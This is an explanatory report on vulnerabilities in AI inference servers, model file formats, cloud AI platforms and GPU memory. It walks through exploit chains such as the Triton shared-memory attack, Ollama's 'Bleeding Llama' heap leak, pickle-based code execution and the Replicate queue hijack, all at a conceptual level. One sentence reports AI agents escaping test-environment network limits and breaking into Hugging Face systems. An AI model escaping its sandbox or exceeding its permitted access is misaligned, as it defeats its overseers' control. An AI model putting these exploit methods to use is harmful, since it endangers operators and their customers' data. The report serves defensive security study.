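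Chen and colleagues used automated code analysis to examine 2,268 Operators and found that over 14%, or more than 300, were potentially vulnerable. When the researchers submitted the study, developers had confirmed flaws in seven of them, and six had received CVE numbers or were about to. Developers may not have answered every report, so the true number of vulnerable Operators is probably between those two figures. A tenant can exploit a vulnerable Operator this way only if the administrator allows the tenant to create requests for it.

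## Analyses of flaws in the serving software itself

The container escapes described so far start from an image or container that the attacker controls. A remote attacker controls neither and can only send data to the inference server, so they need a flaw in the server's own code. Researchers have broken in through requests that the server mishandles, ports meant only for its internal messages, and model files that run code. As with the escapes, most tested their attacks on their own machines and reported the flaws to the developers.

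### How an error message opened Triton

NVIDIA's Triton passes each model to a backend, a component that runs models from one framework. The Python backend is one of the most popular. Other backends use it for some steps, so an operator may depend on it without choosing it.

This backend consists of a C++ program that handles requests and a helper process that runs the model's code. The two exchange data through a region of ordinary memory that any program on the machine can open if it has permission and knows the region's name. The name includes a long random string, which outsiders are not supposed to learn. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how a client without an account could obtain the name and use it:

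1. The attacker sends a very large request. The backend fails to enlarge its memory region and returns an error message containing the region's full name.
2. Triton has a public feature that lets clients register a memory region of their own, which saves sending large inputs over the network. The attacker registers the backend's private region instead, and Triton accepts the name without checking whose region it is.
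3. The attacker sends ordinary inference requests that use this region for input or output. Triton then reads or writes the backend's private memory on the attacker's behalf.
4. The region holds pointers to other memory and the queue of messages between the two processes. An attacker who changes these can corrupt the backend's memory or feed it forged messages, and eventually run code.

Wiz did not publish the details of the fourth step. NVIDIA released the fix, version 25.07, in August 2025, less than three months after Wiz's report.

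SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA rated two of the three vulnerabilities in the chain, CVE-2025-23319 and CVE-2025-23320, as high severity and the third, CVE-2025-23334, as medium. It also reports that CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334 only disclose information. An operator who ranked the three separately might have postponed fixing the medium one, although the attack depended on combining small mistakes.

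A 2026 flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, also began with an error message. When vLLM received an invalid image, its reply included the memory address of an internal object. This undid most of the protection that random memory addresses give, reducing the possibilities an attacker had to guess among from about four billion to about eight, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory. The attacker could then use a flaw in vLLM's video decoder to run commands on the server. Only servers with a video model were vulnerable. Setting an API key did not protect them, because one route processed the video before checking the key.

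The fix removed addresses from error messages in four places in the code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a later flaw in which vLLM's Anthropic-compatible interface still disclosed addresses.

### Bleeding Llama

CVE-2026-7482, named "Bleeding Llama", let an outsider copy part of an Ollama server's memory without running any code on it. Ollama lets clients upload a model file, create a model from it and push the result to a registry, a server that stores models. Clients need no API key for any of these steps unless the operator puts a gateway in front of the Ollama server.

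The uploaded file uses GGUF, a common format for model weights. Its header contains the dimensions of each tensor, an array of numbers. When a client asks Ollama to convert the weights to another precision, Ollama multiplies the dimensions to calculate how many numbers to read. Before version 0.17.1, it did not check whether the file contained that many. If the dimensions multiplied to a million and the file held only a few numbers, Ollama kept reading into the heap, the memory where a program keeps data it is working on. The Go programming language normally prevents this, but Ollama's developers had used a package that switches off the protection.

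Ollama then saved everything it had read as the new model's weights. Most conversions lose some precision and would garble the stolen data, but Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that an attacker could pick one that preserves it. To collect the file, the attacker used the web address of their own server as the model's name and asked Ollama to push the model, completing the attack in three requests.

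Cyera, a data security company, tried this on a server where three users were chatting with a Llama model. The stolen file contained users' prompts, the system prompts (an operator's standing instructions) of other models, and the machine's environment variables, where operators often keep API keys. Engineers also connect coding tools such as Claude Code to Ollama, and the source files and command output those tools send then pass through the same memory.

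The demonstration covered a million 2-byte numbers, or about 2 megabytes, which is less than the leak of the entire process memory that Cyera describes. An attacker could declare a larger tensor or repeat the attack, but couldn't choose what lay next to the file in memory, and a read that went too far would probably crash the server. The leak is still serious, because a busy server would expose a somewhat random sample of recent conversations and keys.

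Published accounts disagree on whether outsiders can reach an Ollama server that runs with its default settings. Cyera says in its customer advisory that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, and counts about 300,000 servers on the public internet. NVD's *CVE-2026-7482*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists the default as 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), many operators override this default with a documented setting that opens the server to all interfaces.

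Cyera reported the flaw on February 2, 2026, and Ollama shared a fix on February 25, but the public CVE record did not appear until May 1. Cyera had warned that users wouldn't know the update was urgent unless it was labelled a security fix, and many probably didn't know during those two months. GCVE lists exploitation as "none", but an attack could go unnoticed because the victim might see only a few valid requests and an upload.

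Operators who cannot update should block outside access to Ollama or put it behind a gateway that checks keys. Blocking the server's connections to unknown addresses would also have stopped the upload. Anyone whose server was open to the internet should replace the keys in its environment variables, because updating Ollama does not cancel a stolen key.

### Key checks and mixed-up requests

vLLM's API key check could fail completely between versions 0.3.0 and 0.22.0, as NVD's *CVE-2026-48746* records. CERT.UG, Uganda's computer emergency team, explains that vLLM decided whether a request needed a key by rebuilding the requested address partly from the Host header, which the client writes. A forged header made the address look like one that needs no key, while vLLM still delivered the request to the model. Servers behind a standards-compliant proxy such as nginx were safe from this flaw because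 the proxy cleaned up the header.

Triton had two similar bypass flaws in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) scores the first 9.8 out of 10 and lists code execution among its possible effects. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) also mentions code execution but scores the second flaw 6.5, with only limited effects on data. Neither record explains how the bypass works, so an operator has little useful information beyond the version numbers.

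Multimodal models accept images and videos as web addresses, and the server downloads the files. If the server doesn't restrict the addresses, a client can make it fetch pages from internal systems, including the cloud provider's metadata service, which can provide credentials to the machine. This attack is called server-side request forgery. GitLab lists a 2025 flaw of this kind in vLLM's download code. The developers restricted the allowed hosts, but two parts of the code interpreted backslashes differently, so a carefully written address got past the restriction. After another fix, the code for one model turned out to download files without using the protected function.

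Other vLLM flaws concern the separation between customers whose requests share a batch, which only the server's own code enforces. In one, a number too large for the space reserved for it could cause the last request in a batch to receive some or all of the answer to the first. In another, a program that converts GGUF weights filled only part of its output, leaving the rest with whatever had been in GPU memory before, possibly another user's data. More than half of the 2026 entries in GitLab's list concern requests that crash or overload the server. These don't expose data, but one customer's request can cut off service to everyone else.

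### Internal ports and unsafe deserialization

A large model may need several GPUs, so an inference server often divides its work among several processes, sometimes on different machines. Many servers pass messages between these processes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, over network ports that no customer needs. Developers frequently left these ports without a key check, presumably because they expected only the server's own processes to connect.

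ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and rebuilds a Python object from it, a step known as deserialization. The function uses pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that pickle data contains both an object's contents and instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out those instructions while loading the data, and they can call a function that runs a system command. By the time the server can check the finished object, the command has already run. Anyone who can send a message to a port read by this function can therefore run code with the server's rights.

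Oligo Security noticed this pattern, which it named "ShadowMQ", in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then found it in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line, so fixing the original project did not fix the copies. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both projects.

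The developers chose different fixes. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, and Modular replaced it with msgpack; both formats carry data without instructions to run. NVIDIA added an authentication code to TensorRT-LLM's messages, which a sender can compute only with a secret key. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but the receiver still has to trust everyone who does. When Oligo published its account, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

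The danger depended heavily on the set-up. According to the project's advisory in Vulners' *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, the vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-30165, affected only an older engine that had been off by default since version 0.8.0. It also affected only models split across several machines, which the maintainers did not expect to be common. An attacker who controlled the main machine there could take over the rest, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026). The flaw was therefore mainly useful for spreading through a vLLM deployment, although the same code in another project could give an attacker initial access.

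SGLang kept accepting untrusted pickle data the longest. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two internal services, one for multimodal generation and one for splitting work between machines, that accepted pickle data from anyone who could reach them. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported the same mistake in a scheduler. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported it in a backup service. All of these flaws depend on optional features. By July the maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but the setting that allowed pickle was still on by default.

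CERT/CC says the scheduler's port is open to the network by default, but according to the security site Antiproof, the code binds to 127.0.0.1 by default. However, every serving example in SGLang's installation guide opens the server to all interfaces, and the project's Docker Compose file puts the container directly on the host's network. Someone who followed the official instructions would have exposed an internal port along with the public one.

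NVIDIA disclosed more deserialization flaws in TensorRT-LLM in July 2026, though these are much less useful to a remote client. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026) concerns ZeroMQ messages in the image and video generation server, and NVIDIA rated the flaw on the assumption that the attacker already has high privileges on the machine. *CVE-2026-47472* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that requires access as the user running the server.

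Unsafe deserialization has also affected vLLM's public interface. Clients can send a prompt as embeddings, the lists of numbers a model works with internally, and vLLM rebuilt these without sufficient checks. This allowed a client to crash the server and potentially execute code on it (CVE-2025-62164). The developers later turned on an extra check while each embedding loaded, but the setting applied to the whole process. According to GitLab's list, a request with two embeddings could bypass the check, because the first to finish loading could turn it off before the other had loaded.

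### Model files that run code

PyTorch, the framework most language models use, traditionally saved weights with pickle, a format that can run code when a file is loaded. An operator who loads such a file from a stranger may therefore run the stranger's code. The attacker never has to contact the server, so a firewall around its ports does not prevent this.

The safetensors format removes this risk from the weights because each file contains a short description of each tensor followed by raw numbers, with no instructions to execute. The format can't be used to detect whether someone has trained the weights to misbehave. It also covers only the weights, and a model usually comes with configuration files, a tokenizer and sometimes Python code. GGUF doesn't store programs in its weights either, yet Ollama leaked its memory because it accepted a false header in a GGUF file.

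The server must also reject the unsafe format. PyTorch can load files in a restricted mode that accepts little besides weights. In July 2026, CERT/CC reported that SGLang could fall back to unrestricted loading for `.bin` files when a client requested a weight update from a model repository.

Scanners check a pickle file for calls to dangerous functions without loading it. They catch known tricks, but a list of forbidden functions has to include every function an attacker could misuse, and Python has a great many. SGLang's own filter used such a list, and an attacker could bypass it to run commands, according to the same CERT/CC note. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026) records a flaw that might allow code execution in TensorRT-LLM's restricted loader, which was meant to make weight files safe. A filter that permits only the few object types a model needs is a better design, though it can still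 contain bugs.

Some new models don't fit the code already in an inference server, so their publishers supply Python files with the weights. A setting called `trust_remote_code` decides whether the server may run them. Leaving it off should mean that none of this code runs, but vLLM has broken that promise several times:

- In CVE-2025-66448, a model's configuration could point to code in another repository, and vLLM downloaded and ran it even with the setting off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) notes that the attack needed two repositories. An operator could have inspected the model's own files and found no malicious code.
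- In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) described a similar flaw, CVE-2026-22807, that ran a model's code while the server was starting.
- The code for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, simply set the option to "true" for some components, whatever the operator had chosen, according to NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-0798*.

NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes a security check in vLLM that did not run when the server was started in Python's optimized mode. The check was meant to stop malicious models from loading dangerous functions, but it was written as an `assert` statement, which Python ignores in that mode.

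Careful operators also pin a model to a version they have reviewed, so that later changes by the publisher cannot reach their server. GitLab's list includes a flaw that made vLLM load some code, image processors and weights from the latest version despite the pin, so operators could run unreviewed parts without knowing it.

Even a model without pickle or Python files may include executable code, because chat models come with a template, written in Jinja2, that arranges messages into the form the model expects. CERT/CC (2026) reported in April that SGLang's reranking feature, which sorts documents by relevance, ran this template without a sandbox. A malicious template could therefore run Python code on the server (CVE-2026-5760). The code ran only when a reranking request arrived, according to The Hacker News (2026), so a test that only loaded the model would not have revealed the flaw. `llama_cpp_python`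 had the same flaw in 2024, and vLLM's developers fixed a related one in 2025. The remedy is to run templates in Jinja2's sandboxed mode.

The table lists the fixes for the most important flaws of 2026. For SGLang's later flaws, it gives the status of fixes when CERT/CC published its notes.

| Software | Flaw | Way in | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | Video request | 0.14.1 | OSV |
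| vLLM | Trust setting overridden | Model files | 0.18.0 | NixOS |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-48746 | Request that avoids the key check | 0.22.0 | NVD |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-41523 | Model files, in optimized mode | 0.22.0 | NVD |
| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | Uploaded model file | 0.17.1 | NVD |
| Triton | CVE-2026-24207 | Request that avoids authentication | 26.03 | Lutra Security |
| Triton | CVE-2026-47481 | Request that avoids authentication | After 26.04 | Lutra Security |
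| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 | Internal ports | 0.5.10 | CERT/CC |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-5760 | Chat template | 0.5.11 | Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-7301 | Internal port | No fix on May 18 | CERT/CC |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | Internal port | No fix on July 16 | CERT/CC |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-15969 and five others | Mostly requests | No fix on July 30 | CERT/CC |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2026-24220 | Internal messages | After 1.3.0 rc11 | Lutra Security |

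### What an intruder gains without escaping

An attacker who runs code as the inference server can already copy the model's weights from disk or memory, because the server has to read them. Some flaws expose the weights without code execution. SGLang has functions for sending weights to other machines, and CERT/CC reported in July 2026 that a remote client could use them to obtain the whole model if the operator had set no API keys.

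The attacker can also read prompts and answers as they pass through the server. Encrypting the customer's connection doesn't prevent this, because the server needs the text in readable form. Wiz points out that an intruder in Triton could change the answers too. Customers might act on altered answers for some time before anyone noticed.

The intruder also gets the server's own keys and often a Kubernetes token. These may be worth more than the model, particularly if the model was free. In SGLang, the `/server_info` page returned API keys and details of the server's encryption key file to outsiders who requested it when the operator had set only an administrator key.

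Finally, the attacker can send traffic from inside the operator's network, and may be able to reach databases, the cloud metadata service and internal ports that a firewall blocks from the internet. An operator can reduce this risk by letting the server connect only to the systems it needs and by giving it credentials with narrow permissions. Neither measure protects the prompts and weights, because the server needs access to them to work.

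## Break-ins to live cloud services, by researchers and by criminals

Most of the attacks described so far ran on the researchers' own machines. A live service has other customers and internal systems that outsiders have never seen, so an attack there better shows how far an intruder can get after the first step. It also raises the question of whether anyone's data was taken.

In 2024, Wiz published tests of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, which all run AI models for customers. Its researchers acted as ordinary customers each time, so they could easily run code on the services.

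### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts a large public collection of models and lets people try them through its Inference API. Wiz copied GPT-2, changed the copy's pickle file so that loading it would run Wiz's code, uploaded it as a private model and requested a prediction from it. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked dangerous ones, but still ran them because many of its users depended on the format.

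The code ran in a pod on Amazon's Kubernetes service. From there, the researchers could query the cloud metadata service, which gave them the node's credentials. To exchange these for a Kubernetes token with the node's rights, they needed the cluster's name. They failed to guess it, but the node's credentials allowed them to list the machines, and they found the name in a label there. With the token, they could list every pod in the cluster and read secrets.

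Wiz describes this as using container escape techniques, but the steps it published involve no flaw in the kernel or the runtime. A request from the pod was enough to obtain the machine's identity. Wiz calls this a fairly common misconfiguration and recommends limiting how many network hops a metadata reply can travel, so that it reaches the node but not the pods on it.

The researchers also tested Spaces, where customers host small applications by supplying a Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image. The finished application ran in a fairly restrictive environment, but the Dockerfile's commands, which run while Hugging Face builds the image, did not. The researchers could use these commands to reach an internal registry that also held other customers' images. They could download and overwrite all of these images, which would have let an attacker put code into other customers' applications.

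Wiz does not report opening another customer's model or replacing an image. It says Hugging Face strengthened the platform and was using its annual penetration test to check the fixes. Hugging Face announced that it had started using Wiz's products to look for vulnerabilities and monitor its cloud settings.

### Replicate, twice

Replicate's customers package their models as containers in a format called Cog. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers uploaded a malicious Cog container and gained root inside it. The environment was still partly protected, because the pod was not privileged and had no Kubernetes token.

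However, the container shared a network namespace with a second container in the same pod, which Replicate calls the "director". The director sends instructions to the model and communicates with the rest of Replicate. It had an open, unencrypted connection to Redis, an in-memory database that Replicate used as a queue for customers' requests. Redis required a password that the researchers did not have. But their container had two capabilities for low-level network access, so they could read the director's traffic and inject commands into the connection, which the director had already authenticated.

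To show this without touching another customer's data, the researchers used a request from a second account of their own. They took the request out of the queue, changed the address where Replicate would send updates, and put the request back. Their server then received the prompt and the answer, and could alter the answer. Other customers' requests went through the same queue.

In Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke explain that the company knew it should encrypt this traffic but thought its containers' network isolation gave it more time. It had missed that the model and the director shared a network namespace. On February 2, 2024, less than 24 hours after Wiz advised it to, Replicate removed the two capabilities from all model containers. By February 20 it was encrypting all internal traffic from model pods. It found no evidence that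 anyone else had known of the flaw or used it.

Both changes protected the connection to the queue, but many customers still shared one queue. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz regained access to it, this time through CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The researchers used another malicious Cog container to reach the node's file system, where they found the Redis password. Encrypting the traffic didn't keep them out because they could log in with that password.

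The same flaw worked on Paperspace, a service run by another cloud provider, DigitalOcean. The node held Kubernetes credentials that could list more than 700 machines. The researchers said an attacker could reach models, source code and customers' secrets, though the secret they show appears to belong to Riancho's own test container. Wiz worked with both companies on fixes. These two cases are better evidence about the toolkit flaw than a laboratory test would be, because they show that real providers relied on the barrier it broke.

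### SAP AI Core

SAP AI Core lets businesses train and run models on SAP's cloud. Customers often connect it to their own storage and databases, so it holds keys to systems outside SAP. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes a break-in that started from an ordinary customer's job, which ran in a pod with very little network access. Istio, which controls traffic between containers, enforced the limits through a helper container in the same pod.

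SAP checked each job's settings and refused the obviously dangerous ones, such as running as root, but it overlooked two. One let the job see the helper's processes and, through them, an access token for Istio's central server. The other let the job choose any user ID except root's. Istio recognizes its own traffic by user ID 1337 and does not filter it, so the researchers bypassed the traffic limits by running their job under that ID.

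Behind them, SAP had treated its internal network as trusted:

- A logging service disclosed the Amazon credentials it used, which opened a store of logs, including logs from customers' pods.
- Six file shares required no password. They held code and training data, sorted by customer number.
- Tiller, the server part of an old version of the Kubernetes package manager Helm, also accepted commands without a password. It disclosed credentials for SAP's internal image registry, and the researchers used it to start a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

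As administrators, the researchers could read customers' cloud credentials in plain text. Wiz illustrates this with credentials from its own account, for Amazon storage, an SAP database and Docker Hub. It also published part of a listing of the file shares, with a folder for each customer, so the researchers saw at least the names of real customers' files. Wiz still says that no customer data was compromised, which presumably means that nobody kept or misused any.

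SAP took almost four months to fix all the vulnerabilities. Wiz reported its findings on January 25, 2024, and SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the affected credentials on February 16. By February 28, Wiz had bypassed the patch with two new flaws. SAP deployed fixes for all of them on May 15.

In the three original tests, the researchers used credentials that a pod could request, a network that two containers shared, and internal services that required no password. They did not break the kernel in any of the tests. All three attacks could have succeeded even if the operator had installed every security update for the kernel and the runtime.

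### PwnEscape and the advice to use virtual machines

In 2026 a security researcher also found a way through virtual machines, the stronger barrier that Wiz recommends between tenants.

The cloud company Vercel sells sandboxes for running untrusted code. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM (a small virtual machine), and the customer's code runs in a container inside it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Vercel treats only the microVM as the security boundary and assumes that an attacker already controls everything inside it, including the guest kernel.

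On August 18, 2026, Vercel offered prizes totalling $1 million for breaking out of its sandbox. Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, writes in *PwnEscape* that the offer came weeks after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got around the network limits of their test environments and eventually broken into systems at Hugging Face. Yibelo wanted to get out of the virtual machine itself. Within three days, his team found a flaw that made this possible, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doing much of the code analysis under human direction.

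The flaw lies in how Linux handles checksums, numbers calculated from a packet's contents to reveal damage in transit. Linux can postpone the calculation and attach two numbers to the packet that mark where to start calculating and where to write the result. A virtual machine can influence these numbers in the packets it sends. The host checked them while the packet's outer network headers were still in place. Once the host had moved past those headers, the same numbers could point into the packet's IPv4 header, which holds its addresses and length. The host then overwrote part of a header it had already checked and accepted. The NVIDIA toolkit had the same gap between check and use, but this flaw is in a part of the system that virtual machines also depend on.

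Yibelo demonstrated the memory leak on Vercel's live service. Each packet the guest sent could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and the guest could keep sending. Leaking a megabyte would take about 33,000 packets, which is not many for a modern server. He showed the other effects only on his own machines, set up to match Vercel's. Two packets crashed the host along with every sandbox on it, and a further attack gave him administrator control of the host. He does not claim to have run commands on any provider's live hosts.

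CVE-2026-99999 is a real identifier, though it looks like a placeholder. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), the kernel's maintainers assigned it and scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The US vulnerability database had received the entry but had not finished its own review, and nobody had reported a real attack.

Vercel confirmed the leak and said that no report in its challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. Host memory could still contain such data. IT Brief New Zealand cites Vercel's firewall as one reason for concern. The firewall runs outside the microVM and can add credentials to outgoing requests, so the credentials never enter the sandbox. This is a sensible way to hide keys from untrusted code, but if the host handles the keys, a leak of host memory might expose them.

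Yibelo praises Vercel for moving quickly to protect its customers, doing its own research, and finding and warning other affected providers. The kernel fix, by Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat, checks in five places that the checksum numbers do not point into the IPv4 header. The fix is deliberately partial. The Hacker News reports that Tsirkin describes it as defence in depth and mentions a fuller check where packets enter the kernel.

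Despite this, virtual machines are still advisable, because they give an attacker much less of the host to work with than containers do. They do leave part of it exposed, because the host's kernel has to process the guest's packets. Yibelo could find no misconfiguration in Vercel's setup and considered it hardened beyond normal industry standards, so more careful settings would probably not have helped. Providers that use virtual machines should also update the host's kernel promptly and keep as few secrets on the host as they can.

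### NHN Cloud

On December 6, 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, announced that attackers had broken into its Gwangju region and installed malware. The company said the attackers had breached containers by exploiting vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's GPU drivers, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), a summary of BleepingComputer's reporting. NHN Cloud also found signs that some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses.

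*Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the site runs AI work for around 200 institutions and companies, and that the first attempt to break in came at about 5:25 a.m. on November 29. NHN Cloud was still trying to determine when the attackers succeeded.

KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) stresses that NHN Cloud named no driver, version or CVE. NVIDIA had published five high-severity driver flaws on September 30, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether the attackers used any of them. If they did, the hosts had gone two months without the update. Prompt updates would not have prevented the breach if the attackers used a flaw that NVIDIA did not yet know about.

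It is also unclear how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors. A driver flaw can take an attacker from a container into its host's kernel, but that reaches only one machine. In response to the attack, NHN Cloud blocked the attackers' addresses and isolated the nodes they had used. It also disabled the API of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges that it believed had leaked, so the attackers may have relied partly on stolen credentials, as Wiz did in its tests.

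Accounts differ on whether data was stolen. The web address of Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit*, contains the words "no data stolen". ThreatRoundup makes the much weaker claim that the company had not confirmed a leak of personal data. NHN Cloud has reported the incident to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and is contacting affected customers individually. ThreatRoundup calls these messages data leak notices, while *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, describes them as notices about the risk of a leak. Given the malware on a hypervisor and the unexplained outside traffic from customers' servers, those customers would be wise to assume their data was stolen and replace their keys.

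NHN Cloud's notice is evidence that criminals have used NVIDIA driver flaws to attack paying customers' infrastructure, but so far it is based on the company's own early findings.

### An old kernel flaw in use

Attackers can keep using an old flaw as long as enough hosts still have it. In June 2026, CISA warned that attackers were actively exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for four years, according to *容器逃逸*, a page on container escapes from the Taiwanese technology site iThome. The security company Kaspersky had already warned of the flaw's use in a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust.

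The flaw is in an older version of control groups, which lets an administrator name a program for the kernel to run on the host when the last process in a group ends. The kernel did not properly check who was setting that name, so a process in a poorly restricted container could name its own program and have the host run it as root. Kernel updates since 2022 include a fix.

iThome's summary names no victims and does not mention AI servers. CISA's warning therefore establishes that the flaw is in criminal use, but not that anyone used it to escape from a model server, or what they took.

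### Services nobody tested and breaches nobody noticed

The cases differ a good deal in what they establish:

| Case | Access shown | Customer data taken | Harm confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Cluster secrets; other customers' images, with write access | None reported | None reported |
| Replicate, 2024 | Shared queue of prompts and answers | Only the researchers' own test request | None found |
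| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Control of the cluster; customers' files and cloud keys | None, according to Wiz | None reported |
| Replicate and DigitalOcean, toolkit flaw | Host files; shared queue; cluster credentials | None reported | None reported |
| Vercel, 2026 | Host memory, about 32 bytes per packet | None shown | None reported |
| NHN Cloud, 2026 | Containers and hypervisors | Unconfirmed | Malware installed |
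| CVE-2022-0492, 2026 | Exploitation by unnamed attackers | Not reported | Not reported |

The columns for the research cases look empty partly because the researchers held back. Wiz chose to demonstrate its Replicate attack on a second account of its own, but a thief with the same access could have read everyone's prompts. The statement "No customer data was compromised" therefore reflects the researchers' restraint as much as the defences.

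The table also does not show how often attempted break-ins succeed. Wiz wrote that it had examined several leading AI services, and it published the ones it got into but did not say how many kept it out. Customers therefore cannot use its results to judge how likely any other provider is to fail. Vercel's results are skewed differently, because the company invited attackers and paid only for a demonstrated break of the boundary, so a great deal of skilled effort went into one unusually well-protected product. A provider that has never invited attackers may have a cleaner public record despite weaker isolation.

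Unnoticed breaches are the larger gap. NHN Cloud had logged the first attempt and could publish its time, but a week later it still could not say when the attackers got in. At Replicate, an attacker who only listened to the unencrypted traffic would have sent nothing to the database and left little for an investigator to find. Replicate's statement that it found no evidence of exploitation is probably true, but it would also be true if someone had eavesdropped for months.

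## Laboratory tests of data left behind in memory

A tenant may be able to read another customer's data without breaking out of a container if the tenant's program is given memory that still holds that data. Researchers have tested for this since at least 2013, mostly on their own machines rather than on commercial services.

### Why data stays, and how to look for it

When a program frees memory, the system usually just marks the space as available. The old contents stay until something overwrites them. In the host's ordinary memory, the operating system overwrites them with zeros before giving the space to a process.

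The GPU's driver, rather than the operating system, manages the memory on the card. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) pointed out that outsiders review the isolation in operating systems thoroughly but could not inspect NVIDIA's closed driver. In *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) conclude that leftover data has been a bigger problem on GPUs than on ordinary processors.

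The standard test uses two programs. The first fills some memory with a marker, a value unlikely to be there by chance, and then ends or lets the second program run. The second allocates memory and reads it without writing to it first. If it finds the marker, data has leaked. Neither program needs administrator rights.

The result depends on whether the first program had ended, how much memory the second one requested, and what happened in between, such as a reset. Failure to find the marker is evidence only about the device, driver and type of memory tested.

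### Early tests, 2013 to 2016

Di Pietro and colleagues tested two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 for data centers and a consumer GeForce GT 640. In shared memory, the small memory inside each of the GPU's processors, a second program recovered everything the first had written, in the same order. This worked only while the first program was still running, because NVIDIA's software cleared that memory before the program exited.

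The much larger global memory, by contrast, was not cleared after the first program wrote its values and ended. A second program that requested the same amount of memory recovered all the values, while one that requested a different amount recovered some of them. The researchers also found that registers leaked the contents of memory another process was still using, but only on the GeForce card.

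They then tried the global-memory leak on a program that encrypted text on the GPU. The attack found the text or part of the key in an average of 30% of attempts on the GeForce card and 12% on the Tesla card. However, the attacking program already had the text and the key, and only checked whether they appeared in the leaked data. A real attacker would have to recognize a key among other data, perhaps by trying candidate keys on the encrypted text.

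*Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* (Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, 2014) found that NVIDIA GPUs sometimes cleared global memory when the driver loaded, but only when error correction was on. Error correction, which some cards have, stores extra check bits with the data so that the card can detect and repair damaged bits. The researchers concluded that the clearing was a side effect of error correction, not a security measure.

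This made the protection easy to lose. Administrators often turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded between programs so that they start faster. In that mode, one user could read another's data even with error correction on. Turning error correction off also removed the protection, and users had a reason to do so because error correction took up 12.5% of the card's memory.

Virtual machines didn't prevent leaks through GPU memory when error correction was off. Maurice and colleagues wrote a marker to GPU memory from one VM, destroyed that VM, started another with the same GPU and found the marker. This happened under both hypervisors they tested. They could not confirm a leak between customers on Amazon's cloud, where error correction was on by default. Amazon told them it was already addressing the problem in the steps it takes before giving a machine to a new customer.

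These studies mostly recovered data that the researchers had planted. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) showed that data left behind by ordinary programs was readable too. The researchers' program filled the GPU's memory with one value and waited for free memory to jump, a sign that another program had just released some. It then copied whatever had changed.

The copied memory contained images as long sequences of pixels with no record of their width. Since neighbouring rows of a picture look alike, similar values recur at intervals of one row, and the researchers calculated the width from that interval. In one test, they recovered all 29 photographs. When they switched from one VM to another between writing and reading, they recovered 25 completely and two in part.

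The researchers also closed a Chrome browser that had displayed a Gmail inbox and recovered 113 pieces of the screen. These included the user's email address, the number of unread messages and some senders' names. The Chrome test ran on an AMD card, so the problem was not limited to NVIDIA.

### LeftoverLocals

*LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, extended this research to language models. The company tested 11 devices from seven GPU makers for data left behind in local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory. One program, the writer, repeatedly filled local memory with a marker, and another, the listener, repeatedly copied out its contents. The listener's GPU code can be under ten lines long. The test also worked between Docker containers.

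Devices from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD leaked leftover data. The devices from NVIDIA, Intel and Imagination returned only zeros, although Google later found the leak on other Imagination GPUs. Arm's devices returned some nonzero values, but Arm examined them and concluded they did not come from a memory leak.

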